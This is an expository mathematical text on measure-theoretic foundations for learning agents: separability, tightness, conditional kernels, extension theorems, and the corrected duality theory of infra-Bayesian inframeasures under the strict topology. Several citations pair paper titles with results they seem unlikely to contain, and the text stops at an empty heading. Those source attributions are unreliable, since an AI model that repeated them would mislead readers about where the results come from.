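In a separable metric space, the balls with rational radii around the points of a countable dense set form a countable base, so every open set is a countable union of such balls. Sigma-algebras are guaranteed to be closed only under countable unions, so having a countable base ensures that these balls generate all the Borel sets. An uncountable discrete space, an example in *Strong Measurability and Adapted Approximations with Applications to Non-Markovian Control* (2026), is not separable. Every subset is open and hence Borel, but if distinct points are all at distance 1, each ball is either a single point or the whole space, and countable operations on balls yield only the countable sets and their complements.

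For an agent, the important case is a pair of observations. Probability theory builds the events for a pair from rectangles A × B, where A is an event for the first observation and B is an event for the second. If both spaces are separable and metric, every open set in the product is a countable union of open rectangles, so the events built from rectangles are exactly the Borel sets of the product topology. The same is true of infinite histories. By a lemma in *A characterization of the strong law of large numbers for Bernoulli sequences* (2020), events that concern finitely many observations generate all the Borel sets of the sequence space, so the probabilities of finite histories determine the probability of every Borel set of infinite ones.

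Without separability, "the second observation equals the first" may not be a measurable event. MacIver (2006), in *Journal of Obscure Results 1*, states the relevant theorem, known as Nedoma's pathology. If a set X has more points than the real line, then the diagonal, the set of pairs (x, x), is not in the product of any sigma-algebra on X with itself. If X is discrete, the diagonal is open in the product space and therefore Borel, but it is still not in the product sigma-algebra.

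The proof is a counting argument. If the diagonal were in the product sigma-algebra, it could be built from countably many rectangles A₁ × B₁, A₂ × B₂, … by taking complements and countable unions. For each point x, an infinite binary sequence records which of the sets A₁, A₂, … contain x. There are only as many such sequences as real numbers, and the space has more points than that, so two different points x and y must have the same sequence. Each rectangle then contains (x, z) exactly when it contains (y, z), for every z, and complements and countable unions preserve this property. The diagonal contains (x, x), so it would also have to contain (y, x), which is impossible because x and y are different.

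This argument requires a set with more points than the real line. If a discrete space has exactly as many points as the real line, we can label each point with its own infinite binary sequence. Two points are then equal when their labels agree at every place, which is a countable intersection of simple events. A physical sensor is unlikely to produce more outcomes than there are real numbers, but a careless idealisation can, such as "the observation is an arbitrary function from R to R".

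Compactness does not prevent the problem. *An uncountable Moore-Schmidt theorem* (2019) applies Nedoma's result to a compact space in which each point assigns a position on a circle to every real number. This space also has a countable dense subset, so separability alone isn't enough either. No metric gives its topology, and without one a countable dense subset does not guarantee a countable base.

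Separability also carries over from observations to beliefs. On a separable metric space, weak convergence of distributions is convergence in the Lévy–Prokhorov metric. Two distributions are within ε of each other if the probability of any event under one is at most ε plus the probability, under the other, of landing within ε of that event. The distributions that put rational probabilities on finitely many points of the countable dense set form a countable dense subset of the space of distributions. An agent can therefore store any belief, to any accuracy, as a finite list of points and fractions. This fails on an uncountable discrete space, because the distributions concentrated at single points are all at distance 1 from each other. If the observation space is also complete, its space of distributions is complete under the Lévy–Prokhorov metric.

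*Strong Measurability and Adapted Approximations with Applications to Non-Markovian Control* also notes that the space of payoffs on R, the bounded continuous functions, is not separable when distance means the largest gap between two functions. As with bounded sequences, the reason is that for every sequence of 0s and 1s, some bounded continuous function takes those values at the natural numbers, and functions for different sequences are at least 1 apart. On R we therefore lose the countable list of payoffs used in the earlier proof that distributions on a compact space form a compact space.

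Some consequences of separability remain when we keep only the Borel sigma-algebra and drop the topology. A standard Borel space has countably many measurable sets that generate its sigma-algebra and distinguish any two points. On the real line, the sets {x : x < q} for rational q are enough. The sigma-algebra generated by measurable rectangles also equals the Borel sigma-algebra of the product topology, whichever Polish topologies we choose to generate the sigma-algebras of the factors. Weak convergence still requires a topology, and approximating one point by a nearby one still requires a metric.

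### Tightness and limits

Completeness, together with separability, ensures that every distribution on a Polish space is tight, meaning that for every ε above 0, some compact set has probability at least 1 − ε. This result is Ulam's theorem. On R, a long enough closed interval will do. On the space of waveforms, it is less obvious that such a set exists, since even a closed ball is not compact.

The proof uses both separability and completeness. For each k, separability provides countably many closed balls of radius 1/k that cover the space, and finitely many of them contain all but at most ε/2^k of the probability. The intersection of these finite unions over all k is a closed set of probability at least 1 − ε. Finitely many balls of any given radius cover this set, so every sequence in it has a Cauchy subsequence. Completeness provides a limit for that subsequence, and the limit lies in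 the set because the set is closed, so the set is compact.

Without completeness, a probability measure on a separable metric space can give every compact set probability 0. By the axiom of choice, there is a set S in [0,1] with outer measure 1 and inner measure 0. This means that every Borel set containing S has length 1 and every Borel set inside S has length 0. With the usual distance, S is a separable metric space, and its Borel sets are the sets B ∩ S for Borel subsets B of [0,1]. We get a uniform distribution P on S by letting P(B ∩ S) be the length of B. If two Borel sets have the same intersection with S, they differ only by a Borel set that misses S. That set has length 0 because its complement contains S, so P is well defined. Every compact subset of S is also a Borel subset of [0,1], so it has length 0 and therefore probability 0 under P. This cannot happen on a Polish space, so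 no complete metric can give S its topology.

The rational numbers have gaps, yet every distribution on them is tight, because some finite set of rationals always carries all but an arbitrarily small part of the probability. The gaps in S therefore do not by themselves explain why tightness fails there. Every distribution on a Borel subset of a Polish space, with the inherited topology, is also tight. More generally, every distribution on a separable metric space is tight exactly when the space is universally measurable in its metric completion, meaning that it is measurable with respect to the completion of every Borel probability distribution on that larger space. Completeness is a convenient way to guarantee this, but it is a stronger condition than necessary.

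Other arguments do need a complete metric. Kosoy and Diffractor consider a process in which each state leads to a credal set of distributions over the next state. Suppose that moving the starting state by a distance r moves this credal set by at most cr, for a fixed c < 1. On a Polish space with a complete metric in which distances are at most 1, repeating the process leads to a unique stationary credal set, one that the process maps to itself. On (0,1] with the usual metric, which is not complete, replacing x by x/2 halves every distance, but there is no stationary distribution because the process drifts towards the missing point 0. Under the complete metric from the updating example, the theorem does not apply, because the same rule doubles |1/x − 1/y| and so no longer shrinks distances.

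### Conditional distributions

An agent that has a joint distribution over two observations wants to predict the second from the first. The elementary definition of conditional probability divides the probability of both by the probability of the first, which usually gives 0/0 for an exact real-valued reading. The agent instead needs a kernel from the first observation to the second that reproduces the joint distribution when averaged over the distribution of the first. Probabilists call this kernel a regular conditional distribution, or a disintegration of the joint distribution.

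*The Statistical Compass* (2026) proves that a conditional probability kernel exists whenever the quantity to be predicted takes values in a standard Borel space. If that quantity is a real number Y, the proof starts with the conditional probability that Y ≤ q for each rational q. Each is determined except on a set of readings of probability zero, and there are only countably many q, so the exceptions together still have probability zero. For every other reading, the conditional probabilities rise from 0 to 1 as q increases, and they determine a distribution on R. For a general standard Borel space, the proof uses a one-to-one correspondence, measurable in both directions, with a Borel subset A of R. The kernel gives A probability 1 for almost every reading, so it can be transferred back to the original space. This last step requires A to be measurable.

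Only the quantity to be predicted needs to be standard Borel. The version in *Measures and all that* (2014) allows evidence from any measurable space and takes the predicted quantity to lie in a Polish space.

The theorem can fail on a space built from S. Let the hidden state be a number in [0,1], and let the events be all sets of the form (B ∩ S) ∪ (C \ S), where B and C are Borel. The probability of such an event is half the length of B plus half the length of C. It does not depend on the choice of B and C, because S and its complement both have outer measure 1. These events are the Borel sets of a separable metric space. Its metric keeps the usual distances within S and within its complement, and sets the distance between a point of S and a point outside S to 1.

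If a sensor reports the number exactly, the agent may ask how likely the state is to lie in S. The probability is 1/2 given any interval of readings, so a kernel would have to give S probability 1/2 for almost every exact reading. But an exact reading identifies the state, so the kernel would also have to put all its probability on the reported number, which makes the probability of S either 0 or 1. No kernel satisfies both requirements. The contradiction does not arise if the sensor rounds to any number of decimal places, because the probability of S is then 1/2 after every reading. *On the equivalence of various definitions of mixed Poisson processes* (2016) uses a set of the same kind to construct random counting processes that have no disintegration.

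### From finite histories to infinite ones

Suppose we specify a distribution for the first observation, another for the first two, and so on, each agreeing with the previous one about the earlier observations. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, there is then a single distribution on infinite histories that has all of these as marginals. Kolmogorov proved this for real-valued observations, and *A Kolmogorov Extension Theorem for POVMs* (2007) states it for arbitrary standard Borel spaces.

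The difficulty is proving countable additivity. Given a decreasing sequence of events, each about finitely many observations, whose probabilities all stay above some ε > 0, one must show that some infinite history belongs to all of them. Tightness solves this, and the proof in *Lecture notes* (2026) uses the corresponding property that events can be approximated from inside by compact sets. One replaces each event with a slightly smaller one based on a compact set, keeping the total loss of probability below ε. Any finite number of the smaller events still have a history in common, so by compactness some history belongs to all of them. If each observation space is compact, the space of infinite histories is itself compact, as in the proof in *Method I revisited* (2026).

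Without such an assumption, the theorem can fail. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen published a counterexample in 1948. One can build a counterexample by splitting [0,1] into countably many disjoint sets T₁, T₂, T₃, …, each with outer measure 1. Let Sₙ be the union of Tₙ and all later sets. Every Sₙ after the first has outer measure 1 and inner measure 0, like S. Suppose that, for every n, the nth observation lies in Sₙ and the first n observations are always equal, with their common value uniform on Sₙ.

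These finite distributions are consistent, because each measures a Borel set by its length. But any extension of them to infinite histories would give probability 1 to the event that the first n observations are equal, for every n, and therefore to the event that all of them are equal. Their common value would have to lie in every Sₙ, and no number does, since a member of Tₖ is not in Sₖ₊₁. The failure also occurs with a single observation space, since attaching the label n to the nth observation puts all the observations in one separable metric space.

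### Histories from kernels, with no topology

An agent's interaction with its environment is usually specified by a sequence of kernels, in which case constructing the distribution on infinite histories requires none of these assumptions. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem says that for any sequence of measurable spaces, and any kernels that give the distribution of each step from the history before it, each starting point determines exactly one distribution on infinite histories. Marion (2025) proves the theorem in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* and checks the proof in the proof assistant Lean. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes an agent-like application in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses a query in R^d based on everything it has seen and receives a noisy real-valued answer.

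The difficulty is the same as in Kolmogorov's proof, but this proof uses the kernels in place of compact sets. Suppose again that A₁, A₂, … is a decreasing sequence of events, each about finitely many steps, with probabilities of at least ε from the starting point x₀. Let fₙ(x₁) be the probability of Aₙ once the first step has led to x₁. The functions fₙ decrease to a limit whose average over x₁ is still at least ε, so for some x₁ every Aₙ still has probability at least ε. Repeating the argument from x₁ gives an x₂, then an x₃, and so on. Each Aₙ depends on finitely many steps, so after those steps its probability is either 0 or 1. Since it is at least ε, it must be 1, and the history x₁, x₂, x₃, … belongs to every Aₙ.

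This theorem does not apply to the counterexample with the sets Sₙ, because its finite distributions do not come from kernels. If the common value so far is a number in Tₙ, the next observation would have to equal that number and lie in Sₙ₊₁, which does not contain it. Tₙ is not negligible, because it has outer measure 1. On standard Borel spaces, conditional distributions always exist, so one can turn any consistent family of finite distributions into kernels. Kolmogorov's theorem for sequences then follows from Ionescu-Tulcea.

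Some beliefs about the future, such as the infra-Bayesian hypothesis "every other bit is a 0", are sets of probability distributions specified without kernels. To get next-step predictions from a distribution in such a set, an agent with continuous observations needs conditional distributions, which always exist on standard Borel spaces.

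## How sets of beliefs behave when the space is not compact

By Ulam's theorem, for any ε > 0, a distribution on a Polish space assigns probability at least 1 − ε to some compact set. That compact set depends on the distribution, so there may be no single compact set that works for every distribution in a given family. On the natural numbers, where the compact sets are the finite ones, let δₙ again be the distribution concentrated at n. Each δₙ assigns probability 1 to the compact set {n}, but any finite set has probability 0 under all but finitely many of the δₙ.

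A set of distributions is uniformly tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under all of them. By Prokhorov's theorem, a set of distributions on a Polish space is uniformly tight exactly when its closure under weak convergence is compact.

The smallest credal set that contains every δₙ is the set of all distributions on the natural numbers. It describes an agent who knows only that a particle count is finite, and it gives a payoff f the value inf f. A bet that pays 1 if the count is at most k and 0 otherwise has a worst-case value of 0 for every k. As k grows, these bets converge pointwise to a sure payment of 1, whose value is 1. Truncating the count at a high number therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's values will be nearly right.

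### Compact almost-support

*Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the 2020 extension to Polish spaces, excludes such beliefs. It describes a belief by the functional h that gives each bounded continuous payoff its value. A compact set C is an ε-almost-support of h if, for any two payoffs f and f′ that agree on C,

|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε · sup|f − f′|.

A functional has compact almost-support if, for every ε > 0, there is a compact set C such that changing a payoff only outside C changes the functional's value by at most ε times the largest change in the payoff.

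For a credal set, this condition is the same as uniform tightness. If every member gives C probability at least 1 − ε, then the expectations of f and f′ differ by at most ε · sup|f − f′| under each member, and so do their infima. Conversely, suppose C is an ε-almost-support, and take a payoff that is 0 on C and between −1 and 0 elsewhere. Its expectation is at least −ε under every member. A sequence of such payoffs can converge to −1 at every point outside C, so no member gives the complement of C a probability above ε.

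The hypothesis that the average count is at most 10 meets the condition, because the numbers up to k form a (10/k)-almost-support. Complete ignorance fails the condition on every non-compact space. Under complete ignorance, a sure payment of 1 has value 1, but a payoff that equals 1 on C and drops to 0 somewhere outside C has value 0.

Some ordinary statistical hypotheses also fail to be uniformly tight. Suppose a reading is a fixed unknown temperature plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The hypothesis is then the set of all normal distributions with variance 1, one for each possible temperature, and their means can be arbitrarily far from zero. To use this hypothesis, the agent must either bound the temperature or put a prior on it.

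### The lower limit as a belief

A stranger example is the functional h(f) = lim inf f(n), defined for bounded functions f on the natural numbers. The lower limit is the lowest number to which some subsequence of the values f(n) converges. Changing finitely many values of f doesn't change h(f), so h describes an agent who, for any given number, is sure that the count exceeds it.

This functional has the elementary properties of an inframeasure. If f ≥ g everywhere, then lim inf f ≥ lim inf g, so h is monotone. The lower limit of a sum is at least the sum of the lower limits, so h is concave. Since f is at most g plus the largest gap between them, h(f) is at most h(g) plus that gap, so h is 1-Lipschitz. Finally, h assigns the constant payoffs 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1.

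Yet no set of pairs (m, b), with m a finite countably additive measure and b a non-negative constant, gives h(f) as the infimum of ∫f dm + b over the set. Suppose some set did. Let fₙ be 0 up to n and 1 afterwards, so h(fₙ) = 1 for every n. The payoff 0 has value 0, so some pair in the set has b < 1/2. For this pair, ∫fₙ dm + b equals m({n + 1, n + 2, …}) + b. By countable additivity, the measure of the tail tends to 0 as n grows, so the sum eventually falls below 1/2. This is a contradiction, because h(fₙ) is the infimum over all pairs in the set, so every pair must give at least 1.

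### Finitely additive beliefs

A set of finitely additive measures does represent the lower limit. A finitely additive measure satisfies m(A ∪ B) = m(A) + m(B) for disjoint A and B, but the rule need not extend to infinitely many sets. The measures needed here have total mass 1 and give every finite set 0. Under any of them, the expectation of f is at least lim inf f, because for every ε > 0, f exceeds lim inf f − ε at all but finitely many points. Some measure attains this bound. There is an infinite set of indices along which f converges to lim inf f, and by the axiom of choice, some finitely additive measure with values 0 and 1 only gives this set 1 and every finite set 0. The expectation of f under this measure is exactly lim inf f. Each such two-valued measure corresponds to one of the points that the Stone–Čech compactification adds to the natural numbers.

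Kosoy and Diffractor considered a version of the theory that admits these measures and evaluates all bounded measurable payoffs instead of only the continuous ones. This version would let an agent update on any event. In the continuous theory, the likelihood of an observation must be a continuous function, so the agent cannot update on the event "the temperature is above 20 degrees", whose indicator jumps from 0 to 1. It can update only on a softened version, such as a report whose probability rises steeply but continuously around 20 degrees.

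They expected that allowing finitely additive beliefs would work if anyone needed it, but only after checking every proof again, since most textbook measure theory assumes countable additivity. Such beliefs can also be odd. Suppose an agent is about to observe a count, and its belief is a finitely additive measure that gives every finite set of counts probability 0. For each n, a ticket pays 1 if the count is n. The agent values each ticket at 0, although the whole collection is certain to pay 1. Any count it observes will have had probability 0, so it can't apply Bayes' rule.

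Caprio, Chen and colleagues require countable additivity in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025, revised 2026). They note that this makes their credal sets a narrower class than Walley's lower previsions, but they accept the restriction because it gives them compactness when the observation space is compact.

A theory can allow discontinuous payoffs and keep countable additivity. *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (2015) has a theorem for functionals on all bounded Borel payoffs. More simply, an agent that already has a set of countably additive pairs can integrate any bounded Borel payoff against each pair and take the infimum. The theory needs finitely additive measures only if it must represent functionals like the lower limit.

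### What was wrong with the first proof

In April 2022, Appel, who had co-written the 2020 extension as Diffractor, reported an error in its proof of the duality between functionals and sets of pairs. The proof used the Hahn–Banach theorem, which gives, for a concave functional h and a payoff f, a linear functional L and a constant b such that L + b equals h at f and is at least h everywhere else. The pair (L, b) can belong to the set only if L is integration against a countably additive measure.

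Whether a continuous linear functional on payoffs comes from a countably additive measure depends on the topology of the space of payoffs. The proof used the sup norm, which measures the distance between two payoffs by their largest gap. On a compact space, the Riesz representation theorem represents every positive linear functional on continuous payoffs by a countably additive measure. On the natural numbers, which are not compact, many linear functionals that are continuous in the sup norm are only finitely additive.

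Appel illustrated the error with the lower limit, which is concave, monotone and 1-Lipschitz but has no representation, so these properties are not enough on a non-compact space. The example does not contradict the 2020 theorem as stated, because that theorem also assumed compact almost-support. The lower limit lacks this property because it assigns value 1 to the constant payoff 1 but value 0 to any payoff that is 1 on a finite set and 0 elsewhere.

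Compact almost-support is enough to fill the gap. Let L + b lie above h, let C be an ε-almost-support, and let g be a payoff with values in [0,1] that is 0 on C. For any M > 0, the payoffs −Mg and 0 agree on C, so h(−Mg) ≥ −εM. Since L + b lies above h, we get −M·L(g) + b ≥ −εM, or L(g) ≤ ε + b/M. M can be arbitrarily large, so L(g) ≤ ε. Thus L gives little weight to anything outside C, and a positive linear functional with this property is integration against a countably additive measure. The representation claimed in 2020 therefore holds, although the published argument for it was invalid.

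Appel also withdrew the 2020 account of distances between infradistributions. He says its ten propositions are correct but are about a slightly wrong metric.

### The strict topology

The repair was to replace the sup-norm topology on payoffs with the strict topology. A sequence of bounded continuous payoffs fₙ converges strictly to f if it is uniformly bounded and converges uniformly on every compact set. On the natural numbers, the payoffs that are 0 up to n and 1 afterwards converge strictly to 0, although they stay at distance 1 from 0 in the sup norm. They converge strictly because they are all bounded by 1 and are eventually 0 on any finite set, and the compact sets here are the finite ones.

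An agent that approximates its belief and its payoff at the same time needs the payoffs to converge strictly. If the distributions Pₙ converge weakly to P and the payoffs fₙ converge strictly to f, then the expectation of fₙ under Pₙ converges to the expectation of f under P. This holds because the Pₙ are uniformly tight, so one compact set carries nearly all the probability of every Pₙ. The payoffs converge uniformly on that set and are uniformly bounded outside it.

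Without the common bound, the conclusion can fail. Let fₙ equal n at the point n and 0 elsewhere, and let Pₙ give probability 1/n to the point n and the rest to the point 1. The payoffs converge to 0 on every finite set and the distributions converge to δ₁, but the expectation of fₙ under Pₙ is 1 for every n.

The strict topology is the finest locally convex topology that agrees with uniform convergence on compact sets for payoffs with a common bound. Locally convex means that every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods, which the Hahn–Banach argument requires. *A generator approach to stochastic monotonicity and propagation of order* (2018) also describes the topology by weighted norms sup|fg| of a payoff f, where the weight g is arbitrarily small outside a large enough compact set. On the natural numbers, g(n) = 1/n is such a weight, and under it the payoff that is 0 up to n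 and 1 afterwards has norm 1/(n + 1).

In the strict topology, the continuous linear functionals are exactly the integrals against finite, countably additive measures that can be approximated from inside by compact sets. On a Polish space, every finite, countably additive measure can be approximated this way. Applying the Hahn–Banach theorem in this topology therefore produces only countably additive measures, as the theory requires.

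The bounded continuous payoffs on a non-compact Polish space X also have a countable dense subset in the strict topology, which they lack in the sup norm. X embeds in a compact metric space K, and the continuous functions on K have a countable dense subset in the sup norm. Given a bounded continuous payoff on X and a compact subset of X, some function in this countable set is close to the payoff on the compact subset and has a sup norm not much larger than the payoff's. The restrictions of these functions to X are therefore dense in the strict topology. If an agent's belief functional is continuous in this topology, its values on these countably many payoffs determine the whole belief.

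### The repaired duality

A functional h is continuous from above if, whenever payoffs decrease at every point to a continuous payoff f, their values under h decrease to h(f). Continuity from below is the same condition for payoffs that increase to f, with values that increase to h(f). By Appel's repaired theorem, a concave, monotone, 1-Lipschitz functional with h(0) ≥ 0 comes from a set of pairs exactly when it is continuous from above.

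For one direction, suppose h is an infimum over pairs. Then the values of h along a decreasing sequence of payoffs converge to its value at the limit. The limit of these values is an infimum over the payoffs of an infimum over pairs. The two infima can be swapped, and the measure in each pair preserves decreasing limits because it is countably additive. The lower limit lacks this property, so it is not such an infimum. The payoffs that are 0 up to n and 1 afterwards decrease to 0 as n grows, but the lower limit of each is 1.

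The harder direction also appears independently in work on financial risk, where analysts value a position by its worst expected outcome over many models. *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on $C_b$* (2022) shows that, on any Polish space, a convex monotone functional can be represented by countably additive measures exactly when it is continuous from below. Replacing h(f) by −h(−f) turns a concave functional into a convex one and exchanges "above" and "below", so this is equivalent to the statement for concave functionals and continuity from above. On a Polish space, the mixed topology in the title is the same as the strict topology.

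Appel then asked when h is continuous in the strict topology, and not merely representable. For the same class of functionals, the answer is a list of five equivalent conditions:

1. For every ε and every bound b there is a compact set such that any two payoffs with absolute values at most b that agree on the set have values within ε of each other.
2. h comes from a set of pairs and is continuous from below.
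3. h is continuous in the strict topology.
4. h comes from a set of pairs, and h(fₙ) converges to h(f) whenever fₙ converges strictly to f.
5. h comes from a set of pairs, and for every bound on the constants, the minimal pairs whose constants stay within it have compact closure.

The tail condition, which looked like a technical addition in 2020, therefore amounts to requiring that small changes in payoffs have small effects. Condition 1 yields continuity along sequences by the following argument. Let fₙ converge strictly to f, with all absolute values at most b. Choose the compact set for ε and b, and let d be the largest gap between fₙ and f on it. Wherever fₙ differs from f by more than d, clip it to within d of f. The clipped payoff agrees with fₙ on the compact set, so its value is within ε of h(fₙ). It is within d of f everywhere, so its value is also within d of h(f). Hence h(fₙ)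 is within ε + d of h(f), and d tends to 0 as n grows.

For functionals on all bounded payoffs, condition 2 is partly redundant, because continuity from below already implies continuity from above. If fₙ decreases to f, then 2f − fₙ increases to f. Since f is the average of 2f − fₙ and fₙ, concavity implies that h(f) is at least the average of h(2f − fₙ) and h(fₙ). Since h(2f − fₙ) tends to h(f), the limit of h(fₙ) cannot exceed h(f). This argument fails when payoffs must stay between 0 and 1, because 2f − fₙ can leave that range. Appel found that some of the five equivalences fail in that setting, although conditions 2 and 3 remain equivalent.

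Condition 1 is weaker than compact almost-support because the compact set may depend on the size of the payoffs. An example is the functional h(f) = inf (f(n) + n − 1), where an adversary can choose any count n but must add n − 1 to the agent's payoff. When all payoffs lie between −b and b, the adversary never gains by choosing n above 2b + 1, so condition 1 holds. But for any finite set C, if the payoff is 0 on C and −M elsewhere, the adversary will choose a count outside C when M is large enough. The value of h then differs from its value at the payoff 0 by M minus a fixed number, which is nearly the whole change M, so h has no compact almost-support.

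*Duality for increasing convex functionals with countably many marginal constraints* (2015) uses a similar condition, which bounds the value of a payoff of size m outside a compact set by ε. For a set of probability distributions, this condition also reduces to uniform tightness.

The examples so far compare as follows.

| Value of the payoff f | Comes from a set of pairs | Tail condition of 2022 | Tail condition of 2020 |
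|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expectation when the average count is at most 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| inf (f(n) + n − 1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| inf f(n) | Yes | No | No |
| lim inf f(n) | No | No | No |

Complete ignorance about a count is thus a legitimate set of distributions, but the theory still excludes it. The new topology admits penalised beliefs like the one in the second row, but an agent that knows only that a count is finite still needs a bound on the tails of the distributions or a penalty on large counts.

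### The space of inframeasures

A theory of learning also needs a notion of convergence for beliefs. In the corrected theory, hₙ converges to h when hₙ(fₙ) converges to h(f) for every sequence of payoffs fₙ that converges strictly to f. A metric produces the same convergence. It takes the supremum over payoffs f of

|h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), (sup|f|)²),

where Lip(f) is the smallest constant c such that f changes by at most c times the distance between points. In 2020 the denominator had contained sup|f| without the square.

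The square matters even when there are only two possible observations. Let hₖ(f) be the smaller of f(1) and f(2) + k, so an adversary incurs a penalty of k for switching the observation from 1 to 2. Once k exceeds twice the size of a payoff, the adversary never switches, and hₖ(f) equals f(1). The beliefs should therefore converge to certainty about observation 1 as k grows. Suppose the two points are at distance 1 and the payoff is M at the first and −M at the second. Then hₖ(f) and f(1) differ by 2M − k for large M. The old denominator is the Lipschitz constant, 2M, so the ratio tends to 1 as M grows, and the old distance between the beliefs and their expected limit doesn't shrink however large k is. With the square, the ratio is largest at M = k when k ≥ 2, and its value there is 1/k.

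With the new metric, Appel shows that the space of inframeasures on a Polish space is itself Polish, and that it is compact when the underlying space is compact. In 2020, compactness had held only for special classes of beliefs, such as credal sets. The space includes one extra inframeasure, which corresponds to the empty set of pairs and gives every payoff the value infinity. Sequences of beliefs whose constants grow without bound would otherwise have no limit.

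If payoffs and values must lie in [0,1], the result for the compact case still holds, but Appel left open whether the space is Polish in general. He proved it only for inframeasures whose minimal pairs each have a weight and constant that add up to 1.

By a version of Prokhorov's theorem, a family of inframeasures with bounded values at the payoff 0 is compact exactly when it is closed and, for each ε and b, a single compact set satisfies condition 1 for all its members. Each of the hypotheses "the count is exactly n", for n = 1, 2, 3, …, meets this requirement on its own, but the family of all of them does not. The 2020 conditions on rules that assign an inframeasure to each observation also required shared compact sets. For a bounded rule, this now follows from continuity.

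Appel offered the 115 pages of proofs for these results only on request. As of May 2026, the contents page of the *Infra-Bayesianism* sequence listed eight posts of proofs for the 2020 extension and two for work on domain theory, but none for the correction. The work on financial risk proves the duality independently. It also shows that a convex monotone functional is continuous in the mixed topology if it is continuous on every set of payoffs with a common bound. But it does not cover the claims about the space of all inframeasures.

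For credal sets alone, Caprio and colleagues have published a proof that if the observation space is complete and separable, the compact credal sets form a complete space under the Hausdorff metric, the standard distance between sets. This space is also separable, because finitely many distributions from a countable dense list can approximate any compact credal set, and so can their convex hull. The space excludes credal sets that are closed but not compact, including complete ignorance on the natural numbers.

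### Ordering beliefs by information

Appel had explored a different approach in March 2021, based on domain theory, which computer scientists use to study partial information, such as the output of a program that is still running. A domain is a partially ordered set in which higher elements contain more information and every increasing chain has a least upper bound. A smaller credal set contains more information, so the least upper bound of a shrinking chain of credal sets is their intersection.

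When the space is compact, a shrinking sequence of nonempty closed credal sets has a nonempty intersection. This can fail on the natural numbers, which are not compact. Let the nth credal set contain all distributions that assign probability 1 to counts of at least n. These sets shrink as n grows, and no distribution belongs to all of them. The extra inframeasure with infinite values fills this gap formally, but it does not describe a belief that any observation could support.

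In the domain setting, the definition of an inframeasure includes continuity from below, called Scott continuity. Payoffs must also be Scott-continuous, so more information can never lower a payoff. The ordinary proof of the duality does not work in this setting, but in April 2022 Appel proved the duality for a broad class of domains by adapting Walter Roth's version of the Hahn–Banach theorem for cones, where subtraction may be impossible.

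One use of the ordering is to find beliefs that a process preserves. On a compact space, an agent can start from complete ignorance and apply the process repeatedly. Each step gives a credal set inside the last, and the limit is the largest credal set that the process maps to itself. For the rule that replaces x by x/2 on [0,1], the successive sets contain all distributions on [0,1], [0,1/2], [0,1/4] and so on, and the limit contains only certainty that x = 0. On (0,1], the corresponding sets have an empty intersection because the space lacks the point 0.

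Caprio and colleagues obtain such limits without assuming that the whole observation space is compact. They consider credal sets that contain a fixed credal set A and lie inside another, B. If an update rule is continuous, respects inclusion and keeps credal sets between A and B, then repeated updating from A converges to the smallest credal set that the rule leaves unchanged, and repeated updating from B converges to the largest. The ordering argument requires only that B be compact, and A keeps the intersections from being empty. Their results on rates of convergence are harder to extend, because a non-compact space would require control of the moments and tails at every step.

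Aryal and colleagues cite work by Edalat and co-authors (2026) as a further domain-theoretic treatment, in which credal sets are structured objects that support refinement and convergence. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) applies similar ideas to an oracle whose published answer can influence the quantity it reports. The oracle's answer is a set of values, such as possible means, and the aim is to find a set that remains correct after people react to it. If the distribution of the outcome depends continuously on the answer and the reported statistic is bounded and continuous, one step for each natural number is enough to reach the least such set in the limit. The statistic must be bounded so that all possible answers lie in a compact set. The theorem therefore covers the probability that a count exceeds 100 but not the mean of an unbounded count.

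## The case for standard Borel spaces and measurable selection in planning

The repaired duality for inframeasures relies on compact sets, continuous payoffs and the strict topology. Planning in a single known environment can do without all of them, because a policy's expected loss is an integral against kernels, which can be defined using only events. Theorists of stochastic control therefore often work on standard Borel spaces without assuming continuity. Many real costs are discontinuous, such as a fine for letting a room get warmer than 20 degrees. Bertsekas (2012), in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, argues that continuity assumptions can be restrictive and hard to verify, while a purely measurable theory is simple to state and very general.

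### Readings as bit strings

Kuratowski's isomorphism theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence, measurable in both directions, between any two uncountable standard Borel spaces. Binary expansion almost provides one between the interval [0,1) and the set of infinite bit strings. If each number gets the expansion that does not end in 1s forever, the only strings left over are the countably many that do. Let t₁, t₂, … be these leftover strings, and let e₁, e₂, … be the expansions of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. If the numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … correspond instead to t₁, e₁, t₂, e₂, …, and all other numbers keep their expansions, every string corresponds to exactly one number. The map is still measurable because it has changed at only countably many points.

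For the purposes of measure theory, a real-valued reading can be treated as an infinite bit string. Rewriting an environment and a policy in terms of these strings doesn't change the expected loss.

The correspondence between readings and binary strings does not preserve distances or limits. The readings 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999, … converge to 0.5, but their strings all begin with 0, while the string for 0.5 begins with 1. A kernel that is continuous in one description can therefore be discontinuous in the other. Kuratowski's theorem also matches the ten-dimensional cube with the interval [0,1], but this does not improve the approximation bounds of Saldi and colleagues. Nearby points in the interval generally do not correspond to states with similar costs and next-state distributions.

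Compactness can change too, since R is not compact but corresponds to the compact space of bit strings. The same can happen with a countable space. If we place the count 1 at 0 and every larger count n at 1/(n − 1), the counts form a compact space, and the credal set of all distributions on them is compact. Complete ignorance about a count then passes the tail condition that it failed before. But a payoff f is now continuous only if f(n) tends to f(1) as n grows, which rules out a bet that the count is 1. Whether infra-Bayesianism admits complete ignorance therefore depends on which payoffs the agent needs to evaluate, and the sigma-algebra does not determine those payoffs.

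No program can compute the bit string of every reading from approximations. If the true value is exactly 0.5, the program must output a first bit after measuring the value to some finite precision. It would then output the same bit for all values close enough to 0.5, and that bit is wrong for the values on one side.

### Making a payoff continuous

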